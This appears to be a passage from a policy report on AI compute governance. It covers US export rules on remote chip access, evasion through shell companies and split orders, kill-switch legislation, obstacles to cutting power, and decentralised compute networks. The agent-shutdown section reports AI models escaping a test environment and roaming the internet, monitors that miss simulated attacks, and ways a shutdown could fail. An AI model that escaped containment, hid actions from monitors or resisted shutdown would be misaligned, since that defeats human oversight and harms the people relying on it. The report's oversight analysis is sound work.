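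Computing power counts as significant when it totals more than 12,000,000 TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, the total can come from one data centre or from several "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre bought its GPUs for European customers and later starts to serve a large Chinese one, whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence. Morrison Foerster says this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers chips installed in foreign-made servers.

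BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see on shopping sites and social media. Data centres that were already providing a significant amount of compute to covered customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Data centres that miss the deadline face restrictions on future exports to them.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that they will end up elsewhere. This requirement applies regardless of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold or whether the customers are Chinese. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The Commerce Secretary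 can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

BIS will decide case by case whether to license remote access for Chinese customers, which is less strict than its policy on selling the fastest chips to China. In January, BIS (2026) moved some chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the applicant meets certain conditions. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the faster B200 does not. A Chinese company that applies to rent B200s abroad would therefore get case-by-case review, while an application to import them would still face a presumption of denial.

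### How many GPUs reach the threshold

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 36,000 TPP, so 334 of them exceed the threshold.

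| Rental by one Chinese company | Total TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s at one site | 11.1 million | No |
| 900 H100s at one site | 14.2 million | Yes |
| 350 B200s at one site | 12.6 million | Yes |
| 300 H100s at each of three linked sites | 14.2 million | Yes |
| 300 H100s at each of three unconnected sites | 4.7 million per site | No |

The last two rows describe the same customer with the same number of GPUs, so the result depends on how "linked" is defined. Three sites that automatically move jobs between them would seem to count as linked, but three unrelated companies that each rent out 300 GPUs would not, unless their systems worked as one. Independent hosts that share marketplace software are harder to classify.

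BIS also leaves unclear whether an operator must add together the compute used by all its Chinese customers. It describes the control in one place as covering compute for "companies" and in another as covering compute for "an entity". The difference matters because two unrelated companies with 400 H100s each would use 12.6 million TPP together, but neither would reach the threshold alone. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves covered customers, and identifies the aggregation method as a key issue for public comments. Until BIS settles the question, the cautious choice is to count all Chinese customers together.

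Total processing performance (TPP) measures speed, so a TPP limit restricts how many GPUs a customer can use at once, not the total amount of computation the customer can do. A company that rents 800 H100s for a 60-hour weekend exceeds the limit, but one that rents 700 for a year doesn't, although it gets about 128 times as many GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for models that may pose a systemic risk.

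The limit still allows serious training. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same TPP. A customer with 760 H100s, just below the threshold, could supply that many GPU-hours in about five months. The limit is also generous for agents, since 760 H100s could run between 1,900 and 15,200 of them at five to 40 agents per pair of GPUs.

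Hosted models are harder to assess because their customers buy text tokens and are not assigned particular GPUs. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, which could include hosted models. At the speed assumed earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, a customer would have to buy about 66 billion tokens a day to keep 760 H100s fully busy.

### A data-centre operator's decisions

Suppose a Malaysian company already owns 2,000 H100s, and a Singaporean firm asks to rent 900 of them. The operator could work through the rule as follows:

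1. **Check the chips.** The rule covers H100s, and the operator can't avoid it by pointing out that it bought them years ago, because a change of use counts.
2. **Trace the customer's ownership.** The Singaporean firm belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. The customer is therefore covered. If it refused to name its parent, the operator couldn't safely claim ignorance.
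3. **Ask what the GPUs are for.** A system that only recommends videos would be exempt. The customer plans to run coding agents, so the exemption doesn't apply.
4. **Add up the TPP.** The order comes to 14.2 million. The operator should also count compute that the same customer uses at linked sites and, to be cautious, compute for its other Chinese customers.
5. **Choose whether to apply.** The operator could offer 750 GPUs instead, a total of 11.85 million TPP. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, this would reduce its income by about $296,000 a month but avoid the licence. If it wants the full order, it has to apply and wait.
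6. **Keep checking.** Another customer may pass into Chinese ownership, or a small Chinese customer may double its order. Either change could require a licence that the operator did not previously need.

The operator needs a licence to import more GPUs because it is in Malaysia, even if all its customers are Malaysian. A US company importing GPUs to the site next door would not need that licence, but it would still need one to give a Chinese customer access to more than 12,000,000 TPP.

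The recommender exemption is the weakest step because it depends on what the customer is running. ByteDance, for example, owns TikTok, which relies on recommendations, but it also develops language models. An operator that looks only at hardware use would struggle to tell the two kinds of training apart, and the customer could switch from one to the other after the operator had checked. A contract can require the customer to report such a change, but the operator would normally have to trust the customer to do so.

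### Data centres inside the United States

The rule probably does not apply to GPUs in US data centres. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its background section says "wherever located", and Stan takes it to cover data centres anywhere. But a licence is needed only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, which in export law means a change of user or use within a foreign country. Selling a GPU to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, and neither is renting it to a Chinese company while the hardware stays in Virginia.

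This is consistent with how the government has treated US data centres. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department, under both Biden and Trump, has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in the United States. A company that needs a licence to rent 900 H100s in Norway may therefore be able to rent them in Virginia without one. Sanctions and other export rules could still block particular customers, such as military ones.

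Lenience towards US sites may be justified, since American officials can inspect them and order them to stop service more easily than foreign ones. But the rule's stated purpose is to prevent covered companies from using American chips to train and run advanced models, and lenience fits badly with that purpose because a model trained in Virginia is as useful to its developer as one trained in Norway.

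Congress could remove the difference by regulating the service itself. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access. The House had passed it by mid-November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it was not yet law. Until it or a similar bill becomes law, BIS has to rely on its power over the movement and use of chips abroad.

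### Evidence of renting and smuggling

The clearest evidence of large-scale renting comes from companies that depend on it. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the London neocloud Nscale rents Nvidia GPUs in Norway and Iceland to Spring, ByteDance's Singapore-based unit. ByteDance once provided 73% of Nscale's revenue. Nscale must now apply for a licence, which it may not get, while it prepares for a $35 billion stock-market listing. A rule based only on the customer's address would not have covered Spring, because Singapore isn't in D:5.

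The case also shows that the rule applies well beyond the five countries with new import licences. Norway and Iceland are US allies, but Nscale's use of American chips there depends on a US government decision.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Besides the earlier estimate of more than 100,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, Nvidia's accounts contain some hints. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) notes that Singapore accounted for a surprising 15% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue in late 2023. This is weak evidence by itself, because sales figures can reflect where a buyer is billed rather than where the chips go.

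ABC News reports that Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with compute from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, and that US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's government has investigated possible false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* includes the headline of another of the outlet's investigations, which links Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Because Megaspeed also rented out compute legally, its total purchases would be a poor measure of how many chips it smuggled, if it smuggled any.

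Renting GPUs abroad and smuggling them need different remedies. An operator in Malaysia can at any time cut off a company that rents its GPUs, but it loses control of them if someone smuggles them to Shenzhen. The new rule could therefore make matters worse if it led Chinese companies to replace rented GPUs with smuggled ones. However, smuggling hundreds of servers and finding a data centre to house them is much harder than signing a rental contract.

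### Checking where a chip is

Investigators can look for smuggled chips by visiting data centres and comparing serial numbers with sales records. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce agents inspected sites with Singaporean police. A visit is a reliable check of which chips are present that day, but the owner can move the servers afterwards.

A remote check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 4 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 400 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, needs at least 25 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip can't be made to look nearby. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because congestion can also delay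 the reply from a nearby chip.

The chip has to sign its reply with a built-in key, or another computer could answer for it. A thief who extracted that key could leave a cheap device in Kuala Lumpur to answer while the GPU worked elsewhere. The attacks on trusted execution environments described earlier make this a real concern, although extracting keys from thousands of chips would take more work than extracting one.

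Location checks are not yet a general legal requirement. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that can report where a customer's GPUs are, but smugglers have no reason to install it. ABC News reports that Senate proposals in November 2026 would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. Even a perfect location check would not reveal remote access, because a GPU in Kuala Lumpur would show the same location whether its user was there or in Beijing.

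### Arguments for and against the rule

The argument for the rule is that a ban on buying chips achieves little if the same companies can rent them. BIS says covered companies could use the compute to develop weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, chair John Moolenaar says China has been exploiting such gaps for years. China's chip shortage strengthens the argument for the rule, since companies that lose access abroad can't quickly replace it with Huawei hardware.

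Heim and Egan made the main case against a broad restriction three years earlier. As in their proposal for customer checks, they wanted to bar only companies on the Entity List from very large amounts of compute, because a provider can switch off rented chips at any time. They argued that banning whole countries would take business from US cloud companies, encourage China to build its own chips and send customers to places with weaker rules.

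They supported a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a training run, which a customer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach. The new rule therefore affects far smaller customers. It partly answers their objection, because it also covers American chips in foreign data centres and so leaves customers fewer alternatives. Their concern about Chinese chips is harder to dismiss. If DeepSeek builds the 160,000-chip Huawei cluster it reportedly plans, the US government will not be able to switch off any of it.

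Data-centre operators' more immediate worries are having to trace ownership across several countries and possibly losing a large customer while they wait for a decision. Morrison Foerster also says BIS makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators of those centres could cite the 2009 opinion to argue that BIS had told the industry such services were allowed. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, about a month before the deadline for existing services, so operators can't safely wait to see whether BIS changes the rule.

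The exemption for US companies is an obvious grievance for the five countries. A Malaysian neocloud needs a licence for each new supply of advanced GPUs, while an American competitor in the same city only has to ensure that its supplier files reports. This could push local customers towards the hyperscalers. A government trying to build domestic capacity would also need American approval. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions both the choice of countries and the cost of compliance.

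China's Commerce Ministry also objected, warning of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The threat gives Washington a reason to enforce cautiously. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with China.

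### Whether BIS can enforce it

A determined customer can hide its parent company. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024), the researcher Tim Fist argues that anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can also afford false documents and shell companies. Renting just over 760 H100s at $2.74 per GPU-hour costs about $1.5 million a month, so even a shell company that cost $50,000 to set up would add little to the bill. Ownership checks will probably work better against well-known companies such as ByteDance, which have much to lose from lying, than against new firms with no reputation.

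Splitting an order is easier still. A company that wants 3,000 H100s could rent 600 from each of five unconnected operators. Each order would total 9.5 million TPP, so the company could stay below the threshold with every operator without lying. As with orders split to avoid identity checks, this would suit running agents better than training models. Heim and Egan suggest that the government regularly collect figures on smaller rentals, which would help to detect split orders, although foreign operators would have to supply figures too.

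BIS has power over operators that want to keep buying American chips, because it can refuse future exports. An operator with all the GPUs it needs has less to fear, at least until it has to replace them. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under export law. These measures would also hurt companies that had followed the rules, so the US government may hesitate to use them.

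BIS has to enforce the rule, but its announcement says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text and that BIS acted on their instructions (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had no precedent in their experience. The announcement followed a public dispute in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting too late on Megaspeed. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that the investigation had begun in 2024 and that Commerce had asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, which by the departments' own account was about a year after the investigation began. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Operators may consider that pace when deciding whether to ignore the 90-day deadline.

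## Shutting off an agent's compute

An agent that is already doing harm may have to be stopped within minutes, whereas a government can take weeks over an export licence. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an op-ed on the congressman's website, the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. At the pace assumed earlier of 50 rounds in half an hour, one agent would complete 9,600 rounds in four days.

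### From alarm to restoration

The first step is to detect the problem. GPU measurements rarely show what an agent is doing, so the alarm usually must come from the company that hosts the model or from a victim. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's new procedure, in which an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

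Monitors also miss a lot. When Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. These results are a poor guide to how often today's monitors miss ordinary misbehaviour, because Anthropic designed the attacks for the test and published the results with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Responders then have to locate the hardware. If the agent uses a hosted model, the company hosting it can look up the account that sent the requests. If the agent runs on rented GPUs, investigators may have to trace a network address through a provider's billing records, which may identify only a reseller.

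Shutting off an agent's compute also requires authority. A provider can usually suspend a customer under its terms of service, but an official needs a legal power to order a shutdown. The order should specify the account or machine, the evidence to preserve and when the order expires. The provider needs staff on call at all hours to receive it.

After the stop, the provider has to prevent a restart. It can block the customer's keys and payment method and warn other providers. If the agent has its own wallet, a stablecoin issuer can freeze it. These measures work much better if the provider has verified the customer's identity. Finally, the provider must restore service to innocent customers, who may need to check whether their own agents stopped halfway through a payment.

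### Account, machine, network or power

An agent stops as soon as its model loses access to the GPU, so responders rarely need the most drastic measure. The timings below are rough estimates that assume the provider is willing to act.

| Measure | What responders need to find | Speed | Who else loses service | Restart and restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | The account | Seconds to minutes | The customer's other projects; all of a reseller's clients | The operator may open another account; easy to reverse |
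| Stop a machine | The server or virtual machine | Minutes | Anyone sharing the server | The provider must also block the account; other customers can move to another server |
| Isolate a network | Every connection to the machine or site | Minutes within one provider; much longer if several carriers must act | Everyone behind the same connections | The machines keep running, which preserves evidence; service returns on reconnection |
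| Cut power | The building and its backup supply | Possibly days, because of the legal process | Every customer in the building | Unsaved work is lost; restarting a whole site is slow |

Some software allows finer control than any of these. According to Axios, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft lets a company halt a single request, session or agent, or its entire account in an emergency.

Who receives the order matters as much as the measure it imposes. In the earlier example of a reseller with 300 clients, the supplier sees only one account with 2,400 GPUs, and suspending it would cut off 299 innocent clients. The reseller can suspend just the client responsible, so the order should go to the reseller first and to the supplier only if the reseller fails to act.

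A narrowly targeted measure also needs less evidence to justify it. Suppose a suspected agent would do $100 million of damage, and a day without service costs each customer $20,000. Suspending the suspect's account is worthwhile if the chance that the suspicion is right is above about 1 in 5,000. Cutting power to a data centre with 1,000 customers costs $20 million even if the suspicion is right, so the chance would have to be above 20%.

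### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would give the federal government explicit power to order a shutdown. The details here come from a draft dated 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud market prices. At $2.74 per H100-hour, that is about 36 million GPU-hours, or 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 40% utilisation. This is five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, which would cost about $8 million at the same rate, far below the bill's threshold. Because the threshold is in dollars, a developer could use twice as much compute before the bill applied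 if GPU rental prices halved.

A company has duties under the bill only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These definitions largely answer the question of whether the bill binds compute providers:

| Company | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|
| A large developer that sells access to its own model | Yes |
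| A cloud company that sells hosted models and earns $500 million from one of them | Probably, if it operates the model |
| A cloud company that only rents out GPUs | Apparently not, because it neither operates the model nor offers it to anyone |
| A mid-sized firm that runs agents on a licensed model | No, because it earns too little |
| An operator that runs an open-weight model for itself on rented GPUs | No, because it doesn't offer the model to others |

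Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The draft has no explicit exemption for them, so a company that earned $500 million from hosting one might still be covered. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions by rule every year and might bring in more companies that way.

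Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. In setting the detailed rules, DHS would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version.

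DHS could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, hiding an action or ability from a monitor, unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage, and loss of control. The draft defines loss of control so broadly that it could cover a system pursuing any goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if nobody was harmed. The main limit on this power is therefore the requirement that DHS respond proportionately.

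It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that one of the models involved was unreleased, so OpenAI earned no revenue from it. The models were also undergoing an internal evaluation, and the bill excludes events during structured testing. DHS could argue that the exclusion ended when the models left the test environment.

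A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's parameters and activity data, notify users and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary. The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue. A company earning $50 billion takes in that much every three and a half hours and might prefer paying the penalty to complying. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

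The bill was not yet law in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Why cutting the power is slow

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what would happen if the US government needed to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

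One proposal ranks responses on a six-step ladder. The steps are monitoring, voluntary disconnection, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the site by the data-centre operator, compulsory disconnection from the network, and compulsory disconnection from the electricity grid. Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. Officials would consider it only if the companies involved could not or would not act, or if nobody could agree in time that the system was out of control.

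Colgan and colleagues concentrate on a scenario in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that investigators can identify, because in a civilisation-wide emergency officials might simply ignore legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on leased capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments from them. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot intervene, because the licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

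The AI Kill Switch Act would probably do little in this scenario. The mid-sized firm would earn too little for the bill to apply, and the developer could stop its own hosted service but not the firm's copy. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail today, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Agents are hard to locate because they need so little hardware. The legal difficulty is that power grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing (Heatmap, *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug*, 2026).

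Backup power is the most concrete obstacle to shutting off an agent's compute. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in summer 2025, after which data centres used backup power for several days.

The US government has relied on data centres' ability to run on backup power. In July, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to switch to their generators so that residents could run air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, an emergency order allowed an electricity distributor to direct very large customers to backup power (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Officials can therefore move a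 data centre off the grid during a power shortage, but the agents inside keep running. Stopping the agents would also require cutting power from the generators and batteries, which the data-centre operator controls.

For this reason, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route when companies refuse to act, and grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop". A court can order the operator to shut down the site or particular machines, including any running on backup power. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but the government first needs time to identify the hardware, find a legal basis for the claim and gather enough evidence to persuade the judge. Preparing the legal papers in advance would probably save more time than giving utilities a new power to disconnect sites.

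The paper covers only US authority and agents that could not quickly resume elsewhere. Its analysis is legal and institutional, with no practical test, so it doesn't show how long a real shutdown would take. An exercise with a willing data centre, a utility and a judge would help to estimate this.

### Who should hold the power

A US government order has already led to one shutdown. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Roll Call reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). If Anthropic had already verified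 its customers' nationality, it could have obeyed the order without cutting off Americans.

In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) uses the episode to argue for the bill, saying that officials had to improvise with a trade law that gave them no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He compares the proposed power to recalls of contaminated food or dangerous toys. The comparison supports giving the government some power to act, but a model that thousands of businesses use every day is harder to do without than a recalled toy.

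The legal basis for the June order is uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible but the facts murky. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his broader argument that the government has great power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review is more sceptical, doubting that letting someone use a hosted model counts as releasing controlled technology, even though a user might train another model on the answers. The Commerce Department's long-standing view that renting out cloud computing was not an export supports that doubt.

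Several critics are more concerned about error. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government can shut down an AI company whenever anyone reports one. A system that acted on any report would give a company's rivals a reason to file them. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, says the June order hurt people who had been using the models to defend computer networks. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks but may have made some of them easier.

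An official with a shutdown power could also abuse it politically, by using it or threatening to use it against a company that had criticised the government. The Kill Switch Act offers some protection because DHS would have to consult two other officials and report every order to Congress. However, all three officials serve the same president, and Congress would receive the report only after the order was issued.

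Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* raises the problem of due process, meaning fair procedure for those affected by an order. It asks who may order a shutdown and on what evidence, and criticises the government for choosing the "fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Under the draft bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during that request. If DHS didn't reply within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives customers no appeal of their own and sets no expiry date for orders.

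Requiring a judge's approval first would give better protection, but it could delay a shutdown by hours in a real emergency. A reasonable compromise would be to let DHS order a stop immediately and have the order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. An innocent company would then lose three days of service instead of the 18 that Anthropic's customers lost. Orders that affect only one account need less scrutiny than those that shut down a model for everyone.

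Dependence on AI makes a wide shutdown dangerous even when the decision is correct. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause disaster. This could plausibly happen if an attacker gained control of the switch and disabled every service that used the model. The bill's option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version would reduce the harm from an official shutdown if hospitals and utilities had tested the replacement beforehand. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that lawmakers have still not settled who may use such a switch, what it would turn off or when its use is justified.

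### Proposals for an international halt

A national order has little force over GPUs in another country. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of international controls that would let governments halt the training of models above a compute threshold. One of its contributors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt.

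The proposal has three parts. Technical controls would build limits into chips, such as a cap on total operations or a restriction on which other chips they can connect to. Traceability measures would track chips from factory to user through a global register and identity checks. Regulation would restrict the production and export of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that each part needs clear rules, a way to enforce them and independent verification. They compare this to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors check the accounts.

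They use compute as the trigger because it is easier to measure than danger, and because tests of a model's abilities can miss unknown risks. An expert panel would revise the threshold regularly, as the government would in Egan and Heim's scheme. The paper's example thresholds are 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a training run and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for a cluster. About 100,000 H100s running at full speed would reach the cluster threshold. On the earlier estimates, a cluster of that size could run between 250,000 and 2 million agents, so a halt at these thresholds would leave nearly all existing agents running and mainly slow the arrival of more capable ones.

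Offline licensing is the part of the proposal that could most easily apply to agents already in use. A chip would need a valid licence to keep working, and withholding the next licence would eventually stop it. Axios describes a similar idea from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank says existing versions of the technology need better protection against sophisticated attackers. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the technology into every one of those chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some hardware controls are not ready and that governments may lack the political will.

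More extreme measures could work without new chips. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, among other responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Both would disrupt communications that hospitals, banks and emergency services need, so governments could justify them only against an exceptionally serious threat.

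Licensing would be far more selective, but its speed depends on how long each licence lasts. If licences last 30 days and expire on staggered dates, refusing to renew one takes 15 days on average to stop a chip, which is much too slow for an emergency. Daily renewal would cut the average to 12 hours, but a day-long failure of the licensing system could then stop every chip that depended on it.

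## Applying provider duties to decentralised networks

A cloud company can usually handle identity checks, export licences and shutdown orders, because it holds the machines, keeps the customer's account and takes the payment. On a decentralised compute network, by contrast, hosts hold the machines, a website signs up most of the customers, a payment service moves the money, and another company develops the software that connects them.

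### Which party could carry a duty

| Party | What it knows | What it can stop | What a duty would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Its own hardware and location; the customer's account or wallet | Any job on its own machines, immediately | The most per customer, because every host repeats the same check |
| Software developer | The code and any public record of rentals | Little directly; it can add a check to the next version | Development work, and the risk that users switch to a copy without the check |
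| Website | Account details, network addresses and orders | New rentals through the site | One check per customer, however many hosts the customer uses |
| Payment service | Wallets and amounts; often the name on a card or exchange account | Further payments | Little extra if it already checks customers, but a mistaken freeze can lock up all of a customer's money |
| Chip maker | The first buyer | Future sales, but not the use of today's chips | New chip designs, which affect every buyer |

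A host can stop a job more reliably than anyone else, but it knows very little about the customer. Identity checks would also be expensive for small hosts. A host that rents out two gaming GPUs at an illustrative $0.40 an hour each, with customers using them half the time, takes in $9.60 a day. One $20 check would use up about two days' income.

The website can check a customer once on behalf of every host, but customers may be able to bypass it. On Akash, for example, they can send an order straight to the blockchain. A stablecoin issuer can still freeze their money, but that doesn't end a rental they have already funded, so an agent with the $36 deposit from the earlier example could run for another day.

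A training system from the company Pluralis Research suggests how to combine the website's knowledge with the host's control. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a service called the Authorizer, which vets each machine that asks to join a training run and gives it a signed credential. Other machines check the signature without contacting the Authorizer. Credentials expire quickly, so Pluralis can remove a machine by not renewing its credential.

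A compute marketplace could do the same for customers. The website would verify a customer's identity and issue a credential, and hosts would have to refuse orders without one. The host would learn that the website had verified the customer, but not the customer's name. This would place almost no burden on a home host, and a customer who bypassed the website would still need the credential. A host could alter its software to skip the check, so the law would have to place a duty on the host as well as the website.

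### Rulings on crypto services and marketplaces

The nearest legal precedents concern crypto services and online marketplaces, and mostly depend on who has control. Under 2019 guidance from the US Treasury's FinCEN, a person who runs a service that makes crypto payments anonymous is a money transmitter and must check customers, but a person who only supplies software for this is not. By analogy, a company that only publishes a network's code would have no such duty, but one that runs the marketplace might. The distinction can be hard to apply. US prosecutors charged developers of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where crypto came from, arguing that they had run the service as well as written its code.

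A US federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts, because nobody could own them and so they were not property. An order against a compute network's code alone may fail for the same reason, so a regulator needs a person or organisation to whom it can direct the order.

Regulators may still be able to sue a network that is controlled by its crypto-token holders. In 2023, a federal court in California held that US regulators could sue Ooki DAO, a trading platform whose token holders voted on how to run it, as an unincorporated association. The court imposed a penalty of about $640,000 and ordered the website to shut down. The ruling is a weak precedent because nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, but it should worry voters on networks such as Akash, where AKT holders also decide the rules.

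Courts have treated websites differently depending on what they do. In March 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim that Coinbase acted as an unregistered broker by offering wallet software that helped users find prices and trade. The EU's Court of Justice was stricter in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), where it held that a marketplace can lose its protection from liability if it helps sellers present or promote their offers. A website that only lists hosts resembles Coinbase's wallet, while one that also ranks them and recommends particular machines looks more like eBay.

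### Three rules for 2,000 GPUs

Imagine a network of 2,000 GPUs, about eight times as many as Akash had in June 2026. It has 300 hosts:

- 250 people at home, with two RTX 4090 gaming cards each
- 45 small firms, with 20 H100s each
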